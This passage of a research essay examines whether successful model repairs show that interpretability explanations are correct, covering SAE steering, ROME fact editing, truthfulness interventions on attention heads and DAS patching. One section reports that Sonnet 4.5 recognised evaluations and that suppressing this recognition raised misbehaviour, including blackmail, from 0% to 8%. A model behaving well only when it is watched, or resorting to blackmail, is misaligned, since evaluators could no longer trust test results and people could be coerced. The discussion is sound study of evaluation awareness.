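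With these pairs, SAE steering on several of the eleven sites came close to AxBench's LoRA score of about 0.6 on this model. In one successful example, which scored 1.5, the model was steered with a feature for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking.

Prompting, the best simple method, still outperformed the SAEs. The comparison with LoRA also gives the SAEs an advantage, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen tested the SAEs on popular topics for which they had already found a well-matched feature. Prompting did better on these topics too, which suggests that they were easier, so LoRA might have improved as well. The SAEs' improvement may also be specific to one family of models, since Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with the SAEs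 available for it.

They also say that, unlike AxBench, they chose the steering strength separately for each feature. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so this is unlikely to explain the difference.

The experiment is better evidence about the labels than about the usefulness of SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen reran it without the filter that estimated each feature's influence on the output, and steering got only modestly worse. In this version, they matched features to tags using only the texts in which the features were active, yet strengthening a feature still tended to produce the topic in its tag. They tuned some settings by looking at steering results, but the method also worked at a layer they left out of the tuning.

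Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering a form of "*controlled* damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research. Their result therefore supports an explanation through an intervention that few people would choose as a repair.

### What a baseline can and can't tell us

A baseline and a matched control test different things. Suppose that an instruction, the baseline, removes a fault 90% of the time, and switching off a feature labelled "sarcasm" removes it 60% of the time. The instruction is the better choice for anyone who only wants the fault gone. But if switching off features with other labels, the matched control, removes the fault only 2% of the time, the 60% success rate is still good evidence that the "sarcasm" feature has something to do with the fault.

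The usefulness of a tool doesn't show that the explanation behind it is right if a method with no explanation leads to an equally useful one. People sometimes argue that it does, but in that case we would expect a useful tool whether or not the explanation was right. As with GRASP and CAFT, the explanation may still be correct, but support for it has to come from something other than the quality of the repair.

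Google DeepMind similarly says that researchers proposing a method should compare it with strong baselines, while those proposing an explanation mainly need to derive a nontrivial prediction from it and test that. One of the team's projects found SAE features that were active when a model recognised a person or thing it knew facts about. Steering with these features made the model invent answers about things it didn't know, or say "I don't know" to easy questions.

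The team points out that many methods can find a vector that disrupts a model's "I don't know" responses. The team finds this case interesting because the search made no reference to refusing to answer, so success was not built into it.

Benchmarks such as AxBench rank methods for controlling models, but there is no equivalent for the explanations behind those methods. Zhang and colleagues note that the field lacks a standard way to evaluate localisation methods, and that many repairs rely on just one such method. Some researchers check whether several methods point to the same region of the model, but this only partly substitutes for a standard evaluation because the methods could share a bias.

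### Faults that training data can't point to

An explanation has the best chance of outperforming other methods when the training data can't distinguish the right behaviour from the wrong one. Suppose that a classifier computes a score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is a relevant cue and x₂ an irrelevant one. If the two cues are equal in every training example, the score is always (w₁ + w₂)x₁. Training can determine the sum of the weights but not how to divide it between them. A classifier that uses only the relevant cue fits the data exactly as well as one that uses only the irrelevant cue, and more data of the same kind won't help. Someone has to know which weight belongs to which cue.

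SHIFT dealt with a fault of this kind by having people judge which features concerned gender. CAFT used the same kind of fault as its proxy task. Every training example contained a misleading cue, and the method had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. When such a repair works, the information about what to remove must have come from somewhere other than the training labels, and the explanation is an obvious candidate.

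But a guess could also have worked. With two weights, a coin toss picks the right one half the time, so one success at most doubles the odds that the explanation is true. With dozens of features to judge separately, guessing is much less likely to produce a clean repair.

This information can come from sources other than the explanation. GRASP relies on the assumption that the strongest pattern in the weight changes is the unwanted one. If that pattern were the skill the developers wanted, GRASP would remove it, and someone who understood what the patterns represented would have an advantage. A comparison on such a fault would be a much harder test of CAFT's labels than the existing one.

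Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests is a practical case in which better data are hard to get. Developers could in principle write tests so realistic that the model mistook them for real use, but Google DeepMind notes that the model can recognise text written by language models, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce such tests. Steering avoided this problem, and the team can't think of a method it would expect to work better.

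The rise from 0% to 8% supports the diagnosis that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the tests. But the vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, and then subtracting it would cause the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely but important to check. Lindsey's team found that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without making it commit blackmail, one of the behaviours under test. So researchers can't choose a vector by whether misbehaviour appears, because they would be selecting for the result they want to measure.

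One way to check would be to subtract the same vector in situations the model already takes to be real. If the diagnosis is right, the model's behaviour should hardly change, because it has no awareness of being tested that could be removed. If misconduct rises by a similar amount, the subtraction itself is probably causing it.

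## Does the repair work only where the explanation says?

Many repairs rest on a claim about location, for example that a certain layer stores a fact or that certain attention heads make a model truthful. Researchers argue for such a claim by editing that part of the model and getting the change they wanted. That result is evidence for the claim only if comparable edits to other parts of the model work less well.

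### Tracing a fact through a model

The best-known claim of this kind concerns where language models store facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which takes three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

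1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle" and the researchers save its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The effect of a state is the probability it brings back:

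IE = P(Seattle, with one state restored) − P(Seattle, with none restored).

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single layer-15 state at the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Needle") recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject once the model has processed its full name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

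### Writing a new fact into one layer

ROME, their editing method, was meant as a test of this account. If a middle MLP works like a lookup table, researchers should be able to write a new entry into it. ROME treats the MLP's output weights W as a memory that takes a key k, which stands for a subject, and returns a value Wk, which carries the subject's properties. To make the key k* return a new value v*, it replaces W with

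Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

This is a rank-one edit abᵀ with a = Λ and b = C⁻¹k*. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*. The matrix C describes how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text, and using its inverse minimizes the disturbance to other entries.

The researchers obtain k* by running the model on short texts that end with the subject and averaging the MLP's activations at the last token. They find v* by optimising for an output of this MLP that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a". So v* shows what the layer could output to produce the new answer, but it doesn't show what the layer stored before.

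In one example, researchers inserted the false statement that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. The edited model then described Curie, a physicist, as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Across 7,500 false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer scored 87.9% on the reworded prompts but only 40.4% on the similar subjects.

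Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at other tokens and layers. It worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where the tracing effects were largest, and they took this match as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts. But both results were averages over many facts. If tracing locates one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 25, the averages can't show whether each is easiest to edit in its own layer.

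### One fact at a time

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison separately for each fact. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then applied ROME at nine different layers, including the first and the last, and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

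(p after − p before) / (1 − p before).

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.97, for example, scores 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97.

If facts are best edited where they are stored, an edit to a layer should score higher when tracing shows a larger effect there. Hase and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, and correlations close to zero at most other layers. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible gain on average.

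| Information used for the prediction | Variation in scores explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| The fact's tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because ROME averaged above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the others, among which there was little variation left for tracing to explain. This ceiling would be a serious objection if they had not found much the same with scores for reworded prompts and for similar subjects, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset and with a second localisation method. With three other editing methods, the tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

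Perhaps inserting a false fact is the wrong job for this kind of knowledge. Someone who knows where a model stores a fact might expect more help with erasing it. Hase and colleagues therefore tested four other tasks, using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

- erase the fact, by making "Spain" less likely;
- strengthen it, by making "Spain" more likely;
- make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject;
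- make the model answer "Spain" even though noise hides the subject.

Tracing results were clearly related to editing success only on the last task, fact forcing. With fine-tuning as the editing method, they explained a further 3% of the variation in success, compared with about 1.5% in the other experiments. Fact forcing has little practical use, and it is nearly a copy of causal tracing, with the same noisy input and the same goal of restoring the right answer. So tracing helped a little with an edit that closely resembled it, and hardly at all with erasing or strengthening a fact.

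These results are weaker evidence against the original account than they first seem, because Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed in many layers, and a successful edit could not show which of those layers held the fact. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream.

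ROME does, however, work distinctly worse when it targets a token in the prompt other than the last token of the subject. The explanation names that last token, so this result supports the claim that the model looks up facts there. Hase and colleagues accept this, but they point out that it is also a result about averages and that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger.

How well tracing predicts the best layers to edit, on average, seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that write by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing effects and editing success across the layers of one model, LLaDA. In the other, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, and edits kept working well in later layers where tracing effects had already declined. Two other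 localisation methods agreed closely with tracing in both models, so agreement between such methods doesn't guarantee that they identify the best place to edit. Even the 0.98 correlation is for layers averaged over facts, and it could be that high in a model where tracing gave no useful information about any particular fact.

Researchers have met the same difficulty with other kinds of edit. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) question whether removing knowledge effectively depends on finding the right parameters. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used supervisors' corrections of AI agents to find the computations behind the agents' failures. None of the quick measurements it tested predicted whether editing those computations would work better than training the model to imitate the corrections.

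### Facts spread over many neurons

A fact may have no single location in a model. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Localization* that the common assumption that a few neurons hold each fact may be too rigid. In a November 2026 study from Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

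One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that ranked 9.11 above 9.8. The neuron adds "John" to the output both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. Transluce's labels for Bible verses and dates could have missed contributions like this too.

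If facts are spread out in this way, they can still be localised, but to a list of neurons along several paths instead of a single place. ROME can't test such a list, because it adds one vector that is strong enough to change the answer whatever the listed neurons contribute. A suitable test would switch off all the listed neurons and check whether the model loses the fact, then switch off an equal number of other neurons that are just as active and check whether it keeps the fact.

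### Pushing a model towards the truth

Facts seem like something a model might store in one place. Truthfulness is broader, but researchers have made similar claims about it. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) started from the observation that a model's internal states often distinguish true answers from false ones even when the model gives a false answer. The study used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model with 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers).

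They trained a separate probe on the output of each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many of the probes did no better than chance, while the best was right 83.3% of the time. They then picked the heads with the most accurate probes and, while the model wrote its answer, added

ασθ

to the output of each one. Here θ is the direction from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength.

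The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". Intervening on the 48 best heads raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%. Using random directions raised it only to 31.2%, and intervening on every head raised it to 35.4%. In Alpaca, a version of the model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the intervention doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. As in AxBench, prompting was a strong competitor. When each method got the same small share of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% with a prompt containing worked examples and 43.5% with the intervention.

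Li and colleagues said that a subset of attention heads seemed to play an outsized role in truthfulness, but they did not claim to understand what the intervention did inside the model. Their comparisons show that the choice of direction matters and that intervening on more heads is not always better. They do not show what would happen if the same intervention were applied to an equal number of other heads.

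### The best edit for each location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made that comparison in Alpaca-7B, using the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They first applied the original type of edit to those heads and to 16 random sets of 16 heads, computing each head's vector in the same way and trying a range of strengths for each random set. The chosen heads did much better than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

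*Neural FOXP2* (2026), which edits a model so that it answers in a particular language by default, uses the same kind of control. It applies its edit rule to random features and counts the failure of these edits as evidence for its mechanism.

The tiny p-value rules out luck, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. Wang and Veitch had selected the heads and computed the vectors from the same activations. If a head's outputs hardly differ between true and false answers, the difference between the two averages is mostly noise, and adding it will have little effect. Edits to the random heads may therefore have failed because the vectors were bad. The lack of a useful vector may itself mean that a head doesn't represent truthfulness, but the probes had already shown that, so the failed edits would add little new evidence.

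To give every location its best chance, Wang and Veitch replaced the formula for the vector with training. Each question in their data comes with a truthful answer y⁺ and a false one y⁻. If π₀ is the probability the original model gives an answer and π is the probability after the edit, then

r = log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]

measures how far the edit has moved the model towards the truthful answer. Doubling the probability of the truthful answer and halving that of the false one gives r = log 4, or about 1.4. Training brings r close to a fixed target, 1/(2τ), which is 1.25 when τ is 0.4. A fixed target stops training from pushing the two answers apart without limit and damaging the model's other behaviour.

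As a benchmark, they first let training adjust the attention output weights in every layer. The resulting model was almost perfectly truthful and informative, far better than with the original intervention. They then confined the edit to selected heads. In each layer, it adds

(a·o) Σ W_h b_h

to the residual stream, where o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, W_h carries the output of head h into the stream, and a and b are what training adjusts. Setting b_h to zero for every other head means that only the selected heads can write the change.

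| Type of edit | Heads with the best probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 heads | Clear improvement | Often no noticeable effect |
| Optimised, 16 heads | About as good as the benchmark | Often just as good |
| Optimised, one head | Not reported | 5 of 24 as good as the benchmark |

None of the five single heads where an edit succeeded had a particularly accurate probe. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited part encodes the behaviour.

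Two details of the method make the result slightly less striking. Wang and Veitch describe the benchmark as fine-tuning the entire model, but it makes only rank-one changes to the attention output weights and leaves the MLPs unchanged. An edit to a single head is also less narrow than it sounds. Training restricts where the edit writes, through the 128 numbers in b_h, but not what it reads. The vector a has 4,096 numbers and takes in the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit that writes through a random head can adjust its strength using information about truth from the other heads. Wang and Veitch mention that they could have used a constant strength instead. That would be a stricter test, and fewer random heads might pass it.

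The heads with the best probes also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model has to give the true answer a higher probability than the false ones listed with it. These heads may have some connection with how the model ranks answers it is given, even if they have no special role when it writes its own. Wang and Veitch don't consider this rigorous evidence either.

### What a head does and what it could do

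Defenders of localisation can object that an optimised edit measures what a head could be made to do rather than what it normally does. If adding some vector to the residual stream makes the model truthful, training may be able to produce a similar vector through many different heads, including heads that normally have nothing to do with truth. The random heads would then be like neuron N in the Colosseum example.

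This is a good reason not to conclude that truthfulness resides in the random heads, but it applies equally to the heads with the best probes. If an optimised edit can make any head carry the right vector, its success in those heads can't show that they normally carry truthfulness. That is enough for Wang and Veitch's argument, since they never claim to have found where truthfulness resides.

The original intervention also tests what a head could be made to do, only with a less effective edit. Defenders might argue that it is closer to what the head normally does, because it takes its vector from the head's own outputs. The direction may be natural, but Li and colleagues got their best results with α at 15 to 20, which means moving a head's output by 15 to 20 standard deviations. A head would hardly ever produce such an output by itself. ROME also tests what a component could be made to do,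 since its optimiser searches for any value that produces the new answer.

A more informative test would limit every edit to values that the head takes on ordinary prompts. If the chosen heads then outperformed random ones, even with the best edit for each, the advantage would be much harder to attribute to the optimiser.

### Several locations at once

A second objection is that truthfulness may be located in many heads. If so, edits should work in many places, and finding several that work would not count against localisation. Some of the original measurements fit this idea. Li and colleagues trained one probe on all the heads together, and its accuracy was 84.4%, only slightly better than the 83.3% for the best single head. If each head held a different part of the information, combining them should have helped more.

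The objection has real force against the experiment with 16 heads. If about 5 in 24 heads are enough by themselves, the chance that a random set of 16 includes at least one of them is

1 − (19/24)¹⁶ ≈ 98%.

So if a set does at least as well as its best member, random sets should nearly always succeed. That would happen whether a fifth of the heads carry truthfulness or are merely convenient channels for an optimised edit. The experiment shows that the 16 heads with the best probes aren't special for this purpose, but it doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

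However, the objection defends localisation by making it vague. Five successes in 24 attempts are compatible with anything from about 7% to 42% of heads, or roughly 70 to 430 of the 1,024. Few people would find it useful to know that truthfulness resides in several hundred unidentified heads. Wang and Veitch give the example of monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a small set of heads, which requires that set to be the only location, or at least a necessary one. Probes on the successful heads were also unremarkable, so if truthfulness does reside there, probing failed to find it.

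Ablation could distinguish the two situations. If several heads carry truthfulness, switching off all of them should make the model much less truthful, and switching off the same number of heads where edits failed should not. Wang and Veitch report no such test. For facts, a model usually gets one wrong only after changes to many neurons. This finding is better evidence of several locations than any number of successful edits, because it comes from disrupting what the model normally uses.

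### What is left of the two localisations

ROME does rewrite facts, and shifting the right heads does make a model more truthful. But given the comparisons, we can't infer from these successes that a particular layer or set of heads is responsible for the behavior.

Wang and Veitch go further and say that edits alone can never provide evidence for localisation. One behaviour in one model is a narrow basis for that claim, and their own figures suggest a weaker rule. Only five of the 24 random heads matched the benchmark. Suppose researchers had named one head in advance, and an optimised edit was certain to work there if they were right. Success would then multiply the odds in their favour by 24/5, or 4.8, raising a probability of 20% to about 55%. With 16 heads, where random sets often succeed too, the multiplier would be not far above 1. The strength of the evidence from an edit therefore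 depends on how narrow the edit is, how often similarly optimised edits fail elsewhere, and whether the researchers named the location beforehand.

The comparisons also don't show that the localisations are false. Hase and colleagues think that causal tracing and editing answer different questions: where a model carries information about a fact, and where a change is most effective. Tracing could correctly locate a fact's information in layers 16–20 even though an edit at layer 6 replaces it. Someone can still believe the tracing result, but has to defend it with evidence other than the edit.

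## Does the repair use the model's own computation?

Even an edit in the right place can correct an answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Neuron N in the Colosseum example was one of these dormant pathways, and it was easy to recognise because it stayed at zero in ordinary runs. Dormant pathways are harder to recognise when a repair acts on a direction, which can combine thousands of neurons. A direction can vary with a concept in ordinary runs, and change the answer when researchers patch it, even if the model doesn't normally use it to reach its answer.

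### A network with three neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network that simply copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

- h₁ = x, with an output weight of 0;
- h₂ = 0, with an output weight of 2;
- h₃ = x, with an output weight of 1.

The output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Neuron h₁ is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron h₂ is dormant, because it could change the output but is always zero.

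To patch along a direction v of length one, researchers replace only the part of the state that lies along v:

h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v.

Suppose they patch from a run with x = 3 into a run with x = 1, along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two hidden states are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), so their components along v are 3/√2 and 1/√2. The patch adds (2/√2)v = (1, 1, 0), and the new state is (2, 1, 1). The output is now 0·2 + 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, as if the input had been 3, although h₃ is still 1.

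| Patch from x = 3 into x = 1 | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ only | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ only | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The patch works because v combines two neurons that would be useless separately. The disconnected neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the dormant neuron turns that difference into a change in the output. Someone who looked only at outputs would have as much reason to say that v represents x as that h₃ does.

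### The same effect in GPT-2

A transformer's MLPs have plenty of room for such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. To avoid the repeated name, the model needs information about whether that name came first or second. According to earlier work on this circuit, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add this information to the residual stream, and later heads use it to find and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 comes between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing to the task.

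The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output. They trained one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer, each intended to make the model choose the wrong name. The table shows how much of the gap between the two names' logits each patch removed on average, and how often the model's choice changed. If a patch removed more than 100% of the gap, the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

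| What they patched | Gap removed | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part that the name-copying heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Without its disconnected part, the direction in the MLP loses most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream keeps most of its own. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the MLP direction's effect, since the test sentences used new names and templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the success of such a patch doesn't depend on anything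 the MLP has learned.

### From patches to edited facts

They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts, they trained a direction that would, for example, make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along this direction often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP instead.

These patches are closely related to the rank-one edits that ROME makes. Suppose that a patch adds the vector c to an MLP's output when the MLP's activation is k. Choose any b for which b·k = 1, and replace the output weights W with W + cbᵀ. For the activation k, the edited MLP returns

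(W + cbᵀ)k = Wk + c(b·k) = Wk + c,

which is exactly what the patch produced. So for every patch along one direction there is a rank-one edit with the same effect at that token. An edit also applies to every other token, so it could have behaved differently overall, but Makelov and colleagues found negligible differences in the model's predictions.

The link in the other direction is only approximate. They imitated ROME's edits with interventions on single directions, and the two were very similar in layers 20–35. Once they removed the disconnected parts, the imitations raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the possible gain. This suggests that Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them because almost any MLP along the way can provide a dormant pathway.

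Makelov and colleagues don't see this as a defect of ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

### A reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they think these directions simply reflect how networks spread information over many neurons. A model's states vary in directions that depend on its inputs, and there is no reason to expect that variation to avoid the disconnected dimensions. Even a direction the model uses will therefore usually have a disconnected part, so a test that removes this part may reject good explanations.

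They illustrate this with h₃, the neuron that everyone agrees carries the signal in the three-neuron network. The part of its direction that lies along the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from x = 5 into x = 1 using only this part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so h₃ seems to fail the test.

However, the 20% depends on using this shortened vector without rescaling it. Patching along a direction normally means rescaling the vector to length one, which makes the output 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but here it has the opposite effect. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, though. The network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and removing the disconnected part leaves both candidates pointing in that direction. Without rescaling, the misleading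 direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as h₃. Either way, the test doesn't identify the right direction in this network, which supports the reply's broader point. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain after the disconnected ones are removed.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the three-neuron network can be described with other axes. If v is one of them, the three contributions to the output are x, −x and x. In this description, v carries a real copy of the input that another direction normally cancels, and the patch disrupts that cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that their example allows this reading but consider it unlikely in real models. It would require nearly exact cancellation in every MLP between two communicating parts, even when the MLP's weights are random.

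In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They regard the MLP direction as a failure to find any structure, since it changed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases. When they repeated the experiment, they got similar results, about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. They also warn that a patch can remove half of the logit gap without changing anything that matters, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is possible, but GPT-2's average gap on this task is 3.5, or odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Removing 46.7% of that gap lowers the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a real shift even if it seldom changes the choice.

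Their objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so training only had to find a direction that produced one particular answer. Such results are weak evidence about DAS when researchers train it on many examples and test it on others. The results are still relevant to repairs, because ROME also fits its new value to one fact at a time.

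Both groups expect to find such directions in many MLPs. They disagree about whether a direction is part of the model's mechanism if it can change the model's answer but its contribution normally cancels out or never arises. This disagreement is partly about whether MLPs and attention heads are the right units of explanation, which patching experiments cannot resolve. For repairs, it is often enough to know how much the unmodified model passes on through the part that the repair changes.

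### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a way to measure this. They copy the whole state at a location from one run to another, which requires no training and transfers everything the model has computed there. They then compare its effect with that of a trained direction at the same location. The trained direction often has the larger effect, even though it is only part of the state. This was true even of the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated, which removed 140.7% of the gap, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream.

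The reason is geometric. Let Δ be the difference between the two states, and let w record how sensitive the output is to each coordinate. If w stays roughly constant, copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ, and patching along a direction d of length one changes it by

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

For a complete set of directions at right angles to each other, these effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

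If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and patching along the remaining direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway patch has a larger effect than copying the whole state because it also changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state does nothing, but the halfway patch still changes the output by 0.5. This works the same way as the three-neuron example, with the first coordinate disconnected from the output and the second dormant.

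Under these assumptions, if θ is the angle between w and Δ, the best single direction has

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. At 45° this is 1.207. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last state before the output. At that angle, the best direction has about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

Whether training finds such a direction depends on the objective. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training favours directions with exaggerated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained directions to minimise the squared error between their effect and T, the change in the output when the whole input changes. They compared the two objectives in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, at the last state before the output, where copying the whole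 state changes the output by exactly T. With cross-entropy, the effect exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could clearly exceed it, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. With squared error, training from the same starting directions produced effects that differed from T by a median of 3%.

They found the same excess inside the network. Across six smaller models, directions trained with cross-entropy had significantly more effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, the trained direction had a positive effect but copying the whole state had no detectable one. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 4% of T, though about one in ten exceeded 43%.

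In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, processed a film review containing the word "cherished". Copying the whole layer-10 state at that word produced a tenth of T, while the trained direction produced 86%. When the researchers held later attention patterns at their values from the unpatched run, the direction's effect fell to 9% of T, so it had worked mainly by making later parts of the model attend more to that word.

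Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a trained direction:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same location. Also measure how much the location adds when another part of the sentence is copied with it in the same layer, and use the larger effect.
2. Divide the trained direction's effect by this number. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
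3. If copying the whole state has no clear positive effect, don't take the trained direction's effect as evidence that the model uses the location.

They also advise repeating the measurement with attention patterns frozen, to see how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can miss a wrong route that produces an effect of the right size. In the three-neuron network, for example, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, so the ratio is one. Tanyel and Ayvaz also tested only swaps between runs, and they say their numbers don't carry over to steering, ablation or weight edits. But the concern about objectives applies to any repair trained to produce the right answer, including the values that ROME writes into an MLP.

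### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A trained intervention becomes harder to interpret as it becomes more flexible. Before researchers can swap a model's internal states to test whether it implements an algorithm, they have to choose a map between those states and the algorithm's variables. Most studies use linear maps, such as the directions that DAS finds.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a restriction and under some assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption, which helps explain the result, is that different inputs always lead to different internal states. If every state identifies its input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer and then choose a state that produces it, so the map does the computing and the network only has to respond to the chosen state.

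Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. Using non-linear maps, they matched language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for the Mary and John task with 100% agreement. The maps also worked for the smallest trained models, which can't do the task. Models further along in training needed less complex maps, so we may be able to learn something about a model from the complexity of its map even when we can't from perfect agreement.

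Linear maps avoid this triviality but may miss information that a model stores non-linearly, which Sutter and colleagues call a dilemma. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. A repair that passes activations through a separately trained network has the same problem, because that network may supply the missing computation itself. Training the same kind of repair on randomised copies of the model, as in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, would show whether the network is doing this.

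### States that never occur naturally

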